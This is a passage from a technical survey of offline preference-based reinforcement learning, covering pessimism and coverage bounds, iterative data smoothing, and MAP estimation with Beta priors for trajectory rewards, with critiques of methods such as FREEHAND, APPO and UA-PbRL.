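*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same gain for offline reinforcement learning in general. With pessimism, the guarantees require good data on only one good policy, rather than on every policy the learner might choose. The text contrasts this with online learning, where the opposite rule, optimism about uncertain options, leads the agent to try them and learn how good they are. An offline learner doesn't get this benefit from optimism because it can't collect new data.

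No method can do much better from the same data. For any coverage term $\Lambda$ of at least 2 and a large enough $n$, Zhu and colleagues construct problems on which every method loses at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. In their construction, the pairs that decide the best choice make up $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons, or 2% when $\Lambda = 10$. The lower bound matches the guarantee in $n$, $d$ and coverage, but it doesn't show that the factor $1/\gamma$ is unavoidable.

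### From counts to coverage

If every option has its own feature, $\Sigma$ becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, the matrix that Shah and colleagues used. Suppose the best option was compared with the reference option $k$ times and no other path in the graph connects them. The coverage term is then $\sqrt{n/k}$. Multiplying it by $1/\sqrt n$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt k$, which does not depend on the total number of comparisons $n$.

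If option 2 is the reference in the three-option example, the best option has been compared with it a thousand times. The coverage term is therefore about 1, and the guarantee is nearly as good as if the whole dataset compared those two options. The guarantee doesn't depend on the single comparison with option 3.

The reference vector $v$ is there because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two options whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures only the second weight, so the value of either option by itself is completely uncertain and the penalty is unlimited. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes the first feature and leaves a penalty factor of at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

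The penalty has no effect when a rare option has won all its comparisons, because the option's estimated reward is then infinite and subtracting a finite penalty leaves it infinite. The theorems avoid this by assuming a limit on the size of the weights. In the bandit simulations of their later paper, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the penalty from a reward table with no such limit, and the pessimistic version overfitted and overoptimised, as ordinary maximum likelihood did. They suspect the missing limit was the reason.

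Defining the confidence set by likelihood avoids the infinity. The set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\zeta$ of the maximum. Suppose an option has won all its comparisons with an opponent whose reward is 0, and let $\zeta$ be 1.92, the usual margin for a 95% interval. The option's pessimistic score, which is its lowest reward in the set, rises from −1.8 after one win to 0.1 after three and 1.6 after ten. The maximum likelihood estimate is infinite in all three cases.

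### Whole trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) introduces FREEHAND, a method that uses likelihood sets of this kind. The reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, including a neural network. FREEHAND scores each policy by how much its expected reward exceeds that of a reference distribution of trajectories, using the reward function in the set that makes this difference smallest. It then picks the policy with the highest score. The natural reference is the distribution of recorded trajectories.

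Their coverage coefficient asks how much larger an error can be on the policy's trajectories than on the recorded pairs. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the true reward gap between two trajectories minus the gap under $r$. Then

$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\text{ref}}\,[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2]}}\right\}$$

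The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most of order $C(\pi)\,\kappa\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$, where $\log N$ measures the size of the class of reward functions (roughly $d$ for linear ones) and $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\gamma$. If $\pi$ is the reference, $C(\pi)$ is 0, so with high probability the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour in the dataset.

This also avoids a limitation of the linear theory. When Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, it contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave its removal as an open problem. They bound the error in the weights, whereas Zhan and colleagues bound the error in the reward gaps, which goes to zero for nonlinear classes too. However, the worst reward in the set no longer has a formula. The class must also contain the true reward, which nobody can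 check for a neural network trained on human judgements.

The factor $\kappa$ makes the guarantee useless for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With total rewards between 0 and 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, and the required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, which is about 485 million. If total reward grows with trajectory length, the bound grows exponentially with length. Asking people to compare single actions helps, because $\kappa$ then depends only on how much one action can change the outcome.

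In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, it's enough that each state and action on the good policy's path occurs often enough somewhere in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for preferences over trajectories. In a two-step version of their example, the agent goes left or right at each step, and the dataset contains only left-then-right and right-then-left. In one possible world each left move earns 1, and in another each right move does. Both trajectories have a total reward of 1 in both worlds, so raters split evenly between them in either world.

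The best trajectory is left-left in one world and right-right in the other, and earns a total of 2. Every policy falls short of that by at least 1 in one of the two worlds, however many comparisons are collected. Yet if the two recorded trajectories are equally common, each move appears at each step in half of the recordings, and rewards for single steps would immediately show which world is the real one. FREEHAND would choose one of the recorded trajectories, or a mixture of them, because they earn 1 in either world, while left-left could earn nothing.

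Coverage of trajectories is a much stronger requirement than coverage of steps. If the recordings come from an agent that chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, each action appears at each step in about half of the recordings, but any particular trajectory has a probability of one in 1,048,576. If the reward function can assign each trajectory its own reward, the bound on the number of comparisons includes a factor of 1,048,576.

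The coefficient $C(\pi)$ can be far smaller, because the class of reward functions limits which errors are possible. If the reward in the same example is known to be a sum of one contribution per step, $C(\pi)^2$ is at most 10. Each random recording then gives some information about every step, so the errors can't be confined to one unseen combination of steps. Ren and Xie warn that learning may be statistically intractable when a trajectory's quality is a nonlinear function of what happens along it.

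### Coverage in language models

For language models, a common measure of coverage is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the trained policy is than the policy that supplied the data to write a given response. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite an earlier study in which the average ratio exceeded $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, during training. They also measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of such a ratio, between two of Google's Gemma models. It was 456.4 when the 7-billion-parameter model supplied the data and the 2-billion-parameter model was to be aligned.

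They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably explodes in realistic settings. The error in their own pessimistic guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $C$ were 72 billion, $C/n$ would stay above 1 until the dataset had 72 billion comparisons. Their method does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it allows cyclic preferences, but the data must cover the target policy against every possible opponent.

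The ratios are large because small differences multiply over the hundreds of words in a response. Ratios this large rule out useful guarantees for reward functions that treat every response separately, but the coefficient can still be small if the reward depends on features that many responses share. In the 20-step example, the ratio is a million and the coefficient is about 3. The theory assumes that the reward model has such features, but whether a real one does is an empirical question.

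A better offline algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every purely offline method. It also cites an earlier result that if the base policy is unlikely to produce the best response even once, any learner that starts from it needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

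Language-model training commonly penalizes the policy for moving away from the original policy. Zhu and colleagues interpret this penalty as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. It is rough because the penalty depends on how unusual a response is for the original policy, not on how many comparisons inform the estimate of its reward.

### Making pessimism computable

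Exact pessimism requires finding the worst reward in the confidence set for every candidate policy, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute in general. They propose, but don't test, replacing the hard boundary of the set with a penalty. The reward model is then trained both to lower the policy's lead over the reference and to keep the recorded preferences probable. Training alternates between gradient steps on the policy and on the reward model.

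Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the game between policy and model into an algorithm, APPO, that has a guarantee and does not construct a confidence set. They present it as the first offline preference method with both a sample bound and efficient computation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, object that APPO needs either known dynamics or an additional function class that contains the true value function.

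Wang and Zhou's alternative first fits a reward model and a dynamics model by maximum likelihood, then repeats two steps. In the first step, it searches for a reward and dynamics under which the current policy does badly relative to the reference, with a penalty for differing from the fitted models on the recorded data. In the second, it shifts the policy towards actions that do well under this unfavourable model. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds.

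Halving the permitted loss multiplies the data required by four in their bound and by up to sixteen in the bound for APPO. The part of each bound that concerns the reward grows fourfold, so the difference doesn't come from the human labels.

Their guarantee is a little weaker than the label "partial coverage" suggests. It contains a quantity $M_P$ that measures how badly the fitted dynamics can fail on the policies the algorithm passes through, as well as on the good policy at the end. If an early policy reaches states that the recordings don't contain, $M_P$ can be large. The theorem also sets the strength of the penalties using the coverage coefficients and $M_P$, none of which a user knows. In practice the user would have to tune the penalties, but an offline learner has no trial runs to tune them on.

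The analysis so far assumes that the learner sees the full state. A chatbot doesn't see what its user intends or has understood, and must infer it from text. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the probabilities of the hidden states with a learned model and computes each trajectory's features from those estimates. Their bound on the reward error has a part that shrinks with the number of comparisons, a part due to regularisation, and a part due to errors in the learned model, which more comparisons don't reduce. A confidence set that accounts only for the error from having limited comparisons would leave out this last part, so it could be too small to contain the true reward.

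They need a condition to stop errors in the inferred state from building up over time:

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the corresponding overlap for observations. If the observations almost identify the state, $\kappa_\Phi$ is near 0 and $\kappa_P$ must exceed about 0.75, so the next state can depend only weakly on the current one. This is a demanding requirement, because a user's goal usually lasts for a whole conversation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors may stay small without it. The analysis covers only the reward and leaves the policy to future work.

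### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed iterative data smoothing because confidence sets are so hard to compute for neural networks. It needs only a change to the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 or 0 for whether the first response won. After each pass through the data, the label moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the model's current prediction:

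$$y_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,y_t+\beta\,P_t(\text{first response wins})$$

The next pass fits the model to the new labels. Zhu and colleagues explain the effect by comparing two speeds. The reward gap of a pair changes at a speed proportional to the pair's share of the comparisons, while every label changes at speed $\beta$. For a common pair, the reward gap reaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the label moves to about one half while the gap is still near zero, which leaves the model no preference to learn.

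For a table of rewards that start at zero, and with small steps, the two updates reduce to something simpler. Every change in a reward is proportional to a change in the labels of its comparisons, so one can eliminate the labels. With step size $\alpha$ for the rewards, what remains is gradient descent on the average loss with the original labels plus the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}\sum_a r(a)^2$$

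This is equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior with mean zero on each reward. Suppose $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ and there are 60 comparisons in total. A pair compared once gets a reward gap of 0.15 in favour of the winner, whereas maximum likelihood gives an infinite gap. A pair compared 59 times, with one side winning 73% of the time, gets a gap of 0.80, whereas maximum likelihood gives 1.

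In the paper's analysis, every reward gap instead returns to zero if training continues forever. This is because the analysis uses one shared label for all the comparisons of a pair, whereas in the algorithm each comparison has its own label. With separate labels, the gaps settle at the penalised values.

Smoothing is related to pessimism but is not a form of it, because it keeps a rarely compared option's score near zero whether the option looks good or bad. Scoring by wins minus losses has the same weakness. A pessimistic score would put a rarely compared option below zero until the evidence improved.

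In the bandit simulation, the smoothed model's loss on new comparisons kept falling until it converged. The policy trained on that model's rewards reached the best option when allowed to move far from its starting point, though this result also comes from the single random run.

In the language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues kept the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss and optimised a 125-million-parameter policy against it. They measured the true reward with the same 6-billion-parameter model that had supplied the labels. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand training steps with ordinary fitting but kept rising with smoothing. Since both methods used validation loss to choose the reward model, smoothing seems to provide a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

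The label step $\beta$ was 0.7 in these runs, so an original label keeps 30% of its weight after one pass and 9% after two. The model then learns mostly from its own predictions, and poor predictions produce poor labels. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model after every pass. The simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment tests smoothing against random label noise but not against raters who disagree systematically.

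## Adding a prior: maximum a posteriori estimation of trajectory rewards

Iterative data smoothing works like a prior whose width is not chosen directly but depends on the step sizes of the training run. In maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, one explicitly chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards, and then finds the rewards that maximise the likelihood multiplied by the prior. With a suitable prior, every trajectory gets a finite reward even after a single comparison, though that reward is not necessarily cautious.

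### One imaginary win and one imaginary loss

Newman builds a prior from the chance $q$ that an item beats the average item. The average item has strength 1, so an item of strength $\pi$ beats it with probability $q=\pi/(\pi+1)$. Before seeing any comparisons, Newman treats every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. To turn this into a prior on the reward $r=\log\pi$, one multiplies by the rate at which $q$ changes with $r$:

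$$p(r)=\frac{dq}{dr}=\frac{\pi}{(\pi+1)^2}=q(1-q)$$

This is the logistic distribution. Half of its probability lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and 98.7% lies between −5 and 5, compared with 0.5% for the uniform prior between −1,000 and 1,000.

The expression $q(1-q)$ is also the probability of winning one comparison with the average item and then losing another, as John Whelan noticed in 2017. MAP estimation with this prior is therefore maximum likelihood estimation with two imaginary comparisons added for each item, a win and a loss against the same imaginary opponent. These additions make the comparison graph strongly connected, so a finite maximum always exists. The opponent's reward is fixed at 0, which also sets the zero point of the scale.

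Davidson and Solomon proposed a Bayesian treatment of the Bradley-Terry model in 1973, and Caron and Doucet proposed another in 2012. Newman considers the logistic prior the most natural choice and notes that full Bayesian methods usually need slow random sampling. MAP estimation avoids the sampling, but it returns only the peak of the posterior, which is the distribution over rewards given the data.

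The location of that peak depends on whether the density is over $q$ or over the reward. Suppose a trajectory has won its only comparison, against an average opponent. The posterior density of $q$ is proportional to $q$, so it peaks at $q=1$, where the reward is again infinite. The posterior density of the reward is proportional to $q^2(1-q)$, which peaks at $q=2/3$, a reward of 0.69. So the uniform prior on $q$ keeps the estimate finite only because we maximise over rewards instead of over $q$. The value 2/3 is reasonable because it is also the posterior mean of $q$.

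### Votes for and against

Newman's prior is the same for every item. Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, gives each trajectory its own prior. It replaces the uniform distribution over $q$ with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$. The same change of variables adds one to each exponent:

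$$p(r)\;\propto\; q(1-q)\cdot q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}=q^{\alpha}(1-q)^{\beta}$$

The prior thus has the same effect as $\alpha$ wins and $\beta$ losses against the average trajectory. Setting both to 1 gives Newman's prior. With $\alpha=20$ and $\beta=10$, the prior favours odds of 2 to 1 with the weight of 30 comparisons. Xu and colleagues describe $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as votes for and against the trajectory.

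Let $w_{ij}$ again be the number of times trajectory $i$ beat trajectory $j$, $P(i\succ j)$ the Bradley-Terry probability of such a win, and $q_i$ the chance that $i$ beats the average trajectory. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

$$\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\log P(i\succ j)\;+\;\sum_i\big[\alpha_i\log q_i+\beta_i\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

At the maximum, each trajectory's real and imaginary wins add up to the number of wins that its strength predicts. Rearranging this condition gives an update for each strength:

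$$\pi_i\leftarrow\frac{\dfrac{\alpha_i}{\pi_i+1}+\sum_j w_{ij}\dfrac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}}{\dfrac{\beta_i}{\pi_i+1}+\sum_j \dfrac{w_{ji}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}}$$

This is Newman's maximum likelihood update with added terms in $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. These terms prevent the numerator and denominator from being zero, so an undefeated trajectory keeps a finite strength.

### Convergence to one maximum

Xu and colleagues prove that the update reaches the maximum of the posterior from any starting point. They adapt Newman's proof, which changes one strength at a time. Let $f(\pi_i)$ be the part of the log posterior that depends on $\pi_i$, and let $\pi_i'$ be the updated value. The inequality $\log x\le x-1$ gives

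$$f(\pi_i')\ge f(\pi_i)+(\pi_i'-\pi_i)\left[\frac{N_i}{\pi_i'}-D_i\right]$$

where $N_i$ and $D_i$ are the numerator and denominator of the update. Since $\pi_i'=N_i/D_i$, the bracket is zero, so no update can lower the posterior. The log posterior is concave in the rewards and has a single peak, so the climb can only end there.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards average to 0. Newman points out that the prior makes this kind of normalisation unnecessary. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the maximum fixes the average of $q$ at exactly one half, but the rewards need not average to 0.

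*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that Newman's maximum likelihood update can fail to converge when all strengths are updated together instead of one at a time. For example, if two trajectories have each beaten the other once, the update sets each strength to the other's current value. If the strengths start at 2 and 0.5, updating them together swaps them at every step, whereas updating them in turn makes them equal after one step.

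Han and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood estimation, not MAP estimation. In the two-trajectory example, a prior with $\alpha=\beta=1$ makes the simultaneous version converge. Near the maximum, each round halves the difference in rewards if each trajectory has one win, but reduces it by only 1% if each has a hundred. The proof of Xu and colleagues doesn't cover simultaneous updates, which software that processes trajectories in batches could easily use.

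Even in its safe form, the update is slower with a prior. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman needed about 12 rounds for maximum likelihood and 185 for MAP estimation. On 35,741 American football plays between 32 teams, it took 15 and 6,000 rounds. The slowdown probably comes from the overall level of the rewards. Real comparisons determine only the gaps between teams, so only the two imaginary comparisons per team can move the level, while each team's roughly 2,200 real plays hold its reward close to those of the other teams. Newman's other timings fit this explanation, since the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons per item. An error in the overall level doesn't change the ranking, but it matters for UA-PbRL, which stops after a fixed number of rounds and uses the differences between the resulting rewards.

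### Records against average opponents

If all of a trajectory's opponents have strength 1, the factor $1/(\pi+1)$ cancels from the update and leaves a simple formula:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\alpha+\text{wins}}{\beta+\text{losses}}$$

The table applies it to five records. In the column for the counted prior, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1, and each win adds one vote to $\alpha$ and each loss adds one to $\beta$. The last two columns describe the posterior with $\alpha=\beta=1$. The lower bound is the value that the reward exceeds with 95% probability.

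| Record | MLE | MAP, $\alpha=\beta=1$ | MAP, counted prior | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | infinite | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.51 | −1.2 |
| 2–1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −1.1 |
| 200–100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 30–70 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −0.84 | 0.22 | −1.2 |
| 0–1 | minus infinite | −0.69 | −1.10 | 1.51 | −3.7 |

Records of 2–1 and 200–100 have the same maximum likelihood reward. The prior moves the first substantially towards 0 and hardly changes the second, as it should. It also lowers the reward for a 1–0 record from infinity to 0.693, but this is still slightly above the 0.688 for 200–100. A policy that follows MAP rewards would therefore slightly prefer the trajectory with one comparison to the one with 300.

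### Using the same comparisons twice

Xu and colleagues propose the counted prior for small, discrete tasks such as their grid. They count each trajectory's wins and losses in the preference dataset and use the totals as $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The likelihood then uses the same comparisons again, so each comparison has twice its proper weight. This is why a 2–1 record shrinks only to 0.51. If the counts started from 0 instead of 1, nothing would shrink, and undefeated trajectories would again have infinite rewards.

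For a long record, doubling the weight hardly changes the estimate, but it makes the posterior too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. The trajectory would then look as reliable as one with twice as many comparisons.

Counting also treats each win as a win over the average trajectory, regardless of the opponent. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, option 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2. Option 2 is weaker than average, so the counted prior gives these wins too much weight, and the MAP estimate of the reward gap between the two options is 1.37 instead of 1. More comparisons would not correct the error, because the counts in the prior grow with the data. Random pairing reduces it by giving each trajectory a wider mix of opponents. These consequences follow from the formulas, but Xu and colleagues do not discuss them.

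### Predicting the votes with a network

Counting is no use when nearly every trajectory is unique, so for continuous tasks Xu and colleagues train a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence, to read a trajectory and predict its $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They use variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute. For a trajectory with $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the vote-counting idea corresponds to maximising

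$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)}\big[W\log q+L\log(1-q)\big]-\text{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

The first term is larger when the predicted distribution makes the observed results more probable. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the uniform starting belief. The expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The gap between them is the divergence between the predicted distribution and the true posterior, so raising the bound brings the predicted distribution closer to the posterior. If the network could output any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each trajectory separately, the bound would be highest at $\alpha=1+W$ and $\beta=1+L$, which give the counted prior.

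As printed, the paper's objective subtracts $\log q$ for each loss instead of adding $\log(1-q)$. This would give a trajectory with 100 wins and 100 losses the same prior as one with no comparisons, so it is probably a misprint.

Two details of the training could affect the result more. The settings list a regulariser weight of 0.1 for this network. If this weight multiplies the divergence term, a single win counts as ten votes, so $\alpha=11$, $\beta=1$ and the MAP reward is 2.5 instead of 1.10. The objective in the paper also uses averages. If the code averages over a trajectory's comparisons instead of summing them, records of 2–1 and 200–100 lead to the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prior would then contain no information about how often people had compared a trajectory, although Xu and colleagues introduced it to provide that information.

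The best argument for a network is that it can pool evidence from similar trajectories. Suppose a rare detour won its only comparison, but similar trajectories won 10 and lost 30. A network that treats them as one group could predict roughly $\alpha=11$ and $\beta=31$ for the detour. Its MAP reward would then be $\log(12/31)$, or −0.95, whereas Newman's prior gives 0.69. Using data to set a prior that many items share is a standard statistical practice called empirical Bayes. Using the data twice in this way does little harm when each item has only a small influence on the shared prior, but it becomes a serious problem when the network is flexible enough to learn each trajectory's own record.

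Xu and colleagues also ran their method with $\alpha=\beta=1$ for every trajectory, and its worst-case rewards were lower in both simulated robot tasks. The learned prior therefore seems to help, though it's unclear from this experiment whether pooling is the reason.

### Shrinkage is not pessimism

Like iterative data smoothing, a symmetric prior lowers the estimated rewards of rarely compared winners and raises those of rarely compared losers. In the table, the trajectory that lost its only comparison has a MAP reward of −0.69, higher than the −0.83 of the trajectory that lost 70 out of 100. The lower bounds reverse the order, with −3.7 for the trajectory with one comparison and −1.2 for the one with 100. A trajectory with no comparisons gets a MAP reward of 0, which is higher than that of any trajectory known to be below average.

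Shrinkage doesn't always prevent a bad decision. Suppose the worthless option 3 in Zhu and colleagues' example wins its only comparison. With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each option, the MAP rewards are about 0.12 for option 1, −0.88 for option 2 and 0.73 for option 3. All three are now finite, but a policy that chooses the option with the highest reward still picks option 3.

A stronger prior would fix this example by ranking option 1 first once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both exceed about 3. Such a prior barely changes the rewards of trajectories with long records. With $\alpha=\beta=3$, the reward for 200–100 is still 0.68. But the right strength depends on the number of rarely compared options, because each one adds another chance that a worthless option will rank first by luck. A stronger prior also makes a good trajectory with few comparisons harder to recognise. A counted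 prior does worse here than Newman's, because it counts option 3's lucky win as two wins and raises its reward to about 1.3.

An asymmetric prior, such as $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$ for all trajectories, could add pessimism by starting each one with a low estimate until comparisons show otherwise. In UA-PbRL, the prior instead follows the observed votes, so a lucky win produces a favourable prior. Any caution has to come from the policy stage, which evaluates behaviour by the worst outcomes under a distribution of rewards. This requires a measure of spread for each reward, which a MAP estimate doesn't provide.

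### Where the variance comes from

To supply the width, Xu and colleagues train a second transformer as the reward model. For each step of a segment it outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Training draws a reward for every step from the corresponding Gaussian distribution and adds the draws up to a segment total $\hat r^0$. It then applies the MAP update $K$ times to get an improved total $\hat r^K$, and adjusts the network to reduce

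$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r^K-\hat r^0)^2\big]$$

Repeating the draw gives several values of $\hat r^K$ for one segment, and Xu and colleagues treat the spread of these values as uncertainty. But their theorem implies that the update converges to the same maximum from every starting point, so the spread would disappear if $K$ were large enough, even for a trajectory with one comparison.

They partly concede this in an appendix, where they write that the values may not be exactly the MAP solution after a fixed number of rounds. They argue that the values are still distinct points within the posterior, whose variance carries information, and that larger $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lead to a smaller variance.

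A value can lie within the posterior without being a random draw from it. With opponents held at strength 1, the update reaches its final value after one round, regardless of the starting value. The spread for a 1–0 record is then zero, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 1.51. Any spread in practice must come from opponents whose own rewards have not converged.

The remaining spread can also be largest where the data are most plentiful. Suppose two trajectories have been compared only with each other, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the update changes them in turn. If each has won 100 times, about 82% of a small initial spread in their common level remains after ten rounds. If each has won once, about a millionth remains. Raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the number of votes removes the spread faster in both cases, as Xu and colleagues expect, but with a counted prior, more of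 it still remains for the pair with more comparisons.

The result reverses when a trajectory is compared with many different opponents whose errors are independent, because those errors average out. After one round with $\alpha=\beta=1$, the spread is about 0.35 of its initial size for a trajectory with a 1–1 record and about 0.07 for one with a 100–100 record. The rarely compared trajectory correctly has the larger spread, but the size of each spread still depends on the network's initial variance.

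The loss also pushes the variance towards zero. It reaches zero only if every draw equals its own updated value. Since the update has a single fixed point, every draw must then equal the MAP reward, which leaves no variance. The same pressure appears when the target $\hat r^K$ is held fixed. If the network's total has mean $M$ and variance $S^2$, the expected loss is $(M-\hat r^K)^2+S^2$, so reducing $S^2$ always lowers it. A loss based on the Gaussian likelihood of the targets would avoid this, because it penalises a variance that is too small for the scatter in the targets. The learned variance would still measure uncertainty in the reward only if that scatter reflected the amount of evidence.

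Xu and colleagues do find higher variances in the noisy part of their grid, but these need not come from the posterior. Training may not have run long enough to remove the variance there. The network also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units and adds variation of its own if it stays on when the rewards are drawn.

The uncertainty in the total reward also depends on whether errors are independent across steps. If each of 100 steps has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 1. But an error from too few comparisons usually affects similar steps in the same way. If the 100 steps are similar and the model overrates each by 0.1, the total is off by 10. Missing data can cause this persistent error even when the reward itself isn't random, so independent noise at each step doesn't describe it.

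### Disagreement between people

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already combined a MAP objective, an informative prior and a risk-averse policy in a workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. There, they attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds, which make their preferences vary. In the 2025 version, they used the same approach but attributed the uncertainty mainly to some trajectories being compared less often than others.

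A Beta prior fits the later explanation better. If a thousand people split 600 to 400 because they want different things, starting each vote count at 1 gives a Beta distribution with $\alpha=601$ and $\beta=401$. Its standard deviation on the reward scale is only 0.06, so the estimate of the average preference would be very precise, even though 400 people disagree with it. If five people split 3 to 2, the standard deviation is 0.82. The Beta distribution is therefore wide when there are few votes, and lasting disagreement doesn't widen it.

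A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless returns to disagreement. It adapts the approach to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, much as image generators do. Its method, Diff-UAPA, adjusts the policy to one group of users after another and uses a Beta prior to limit the effect of inconsistent preferences between groups. It works without a reward function and, much like the model of Knox and colleagues, assumes that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best behaviour.

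Miao and colleagues report reliable alignment on simulated and real robots under several patterns of human preference. These results support using a Beta prior to combine groups, which is a different task from identifying rarely compared trajectories in a fixed dataset. Still, learning from groups in sequence can avoid using the same data twice, because earlier groups' choices can form the prior for a later group, whose own choices enter only through the likelihood.

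### Old comparisons as a prior for new questions

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a whole offline dataset in this way in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. Their learner starts with a Gaussian prior over the weights of a linear reward and a separate prior over the environment's dynamics. It updates both with the offline data. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for a phase in which the learner can ask for new comparisons, so each offline comparison counts once.

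The likelihood accounts for the rater's competence with two numbers. One measures how deliberately the rater chooses, from picking at random to always picking the trajectory that the rater scores higher. The other measures how close the rater's idea of the reward is to the true reward. Labels from a careless or ill-informed rater therefore move the posterior less. UA-PbRL instead gives every label equal weight.

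In each new episode, the learner samples two models of the rewards and dynamics from the posterior. It computes the best policy for each sample, runs both policies and obtains a preference between the two trajectories. Where the posterior is wide, the two samples tend to differ, so the new comparisons focus on behaviour whose value is still uncertain. After the last episode, the learner computes a policy from the MAP estimate.

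Leaving out logarithms, their bound on the final policy's loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta\,S^2AH^3}{K}}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ new episodes. The factor $\delta$ falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, at a rate that depends on an upper limit on the rater's chance of preferring the worse trajectory. With 1,000 comparisons, $\delta$ is below $10^{-13}$ if that limit is 0.5, but about 0.78 if it is 0.9.

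The bound has no term for coverage, and it can't hold for every offline dataset. In Zhan and colleagues' two-step example, the dataset contains only left-then-right and right-then-left, and no number of comparisons between them can show whether left or right is better. The exponential gain must therefore depend on the dataset containing evidence about the best policy.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the method on two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar. The loss fell with more offline comparisons and with more competent raters. The method also did better than two earlier algorithms, but only one of these received the offline data, so part of the method's advantage over the other may come from having more information.

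Exact posterior draws are too hard to compute, so the method approximates them by solving altered versions of the MAP problem. For each draw, it keeps each offline comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75, shifts the centre of the prior at random, and solves for the best rewards. The differences between draws come from the altered data and prior, so solving each version more thoroughly doesn't remove them. This avoids the main weakness of the variance in UA-PbRL.

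Dropping comparisons does not by itself produce enough spread in the reward estimates for rarely compared trajectories. For a trajectory with a 1–0 record against an average opponent, the MAP reward under Newman's prior is 0.69 if the comparison is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The resulting standard deviation is 0.34, compared with 1.51 for the true posterior. For a 200–100 record, dropping comparisons gives 0.10, close to the posterior's 0.12. The random shifts of the prior therefore have to supply most of the spread for rarely compared trajectories. A strictly offline learner could use the same procedure, since solving altered versions of the problem requires no new labels. It would need to score each policy by a low value among the draws, because it can't resolve the uncertainty by requesting another comparison.

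## Measurements: do uncertainty estimates identify the unreliable rewards?

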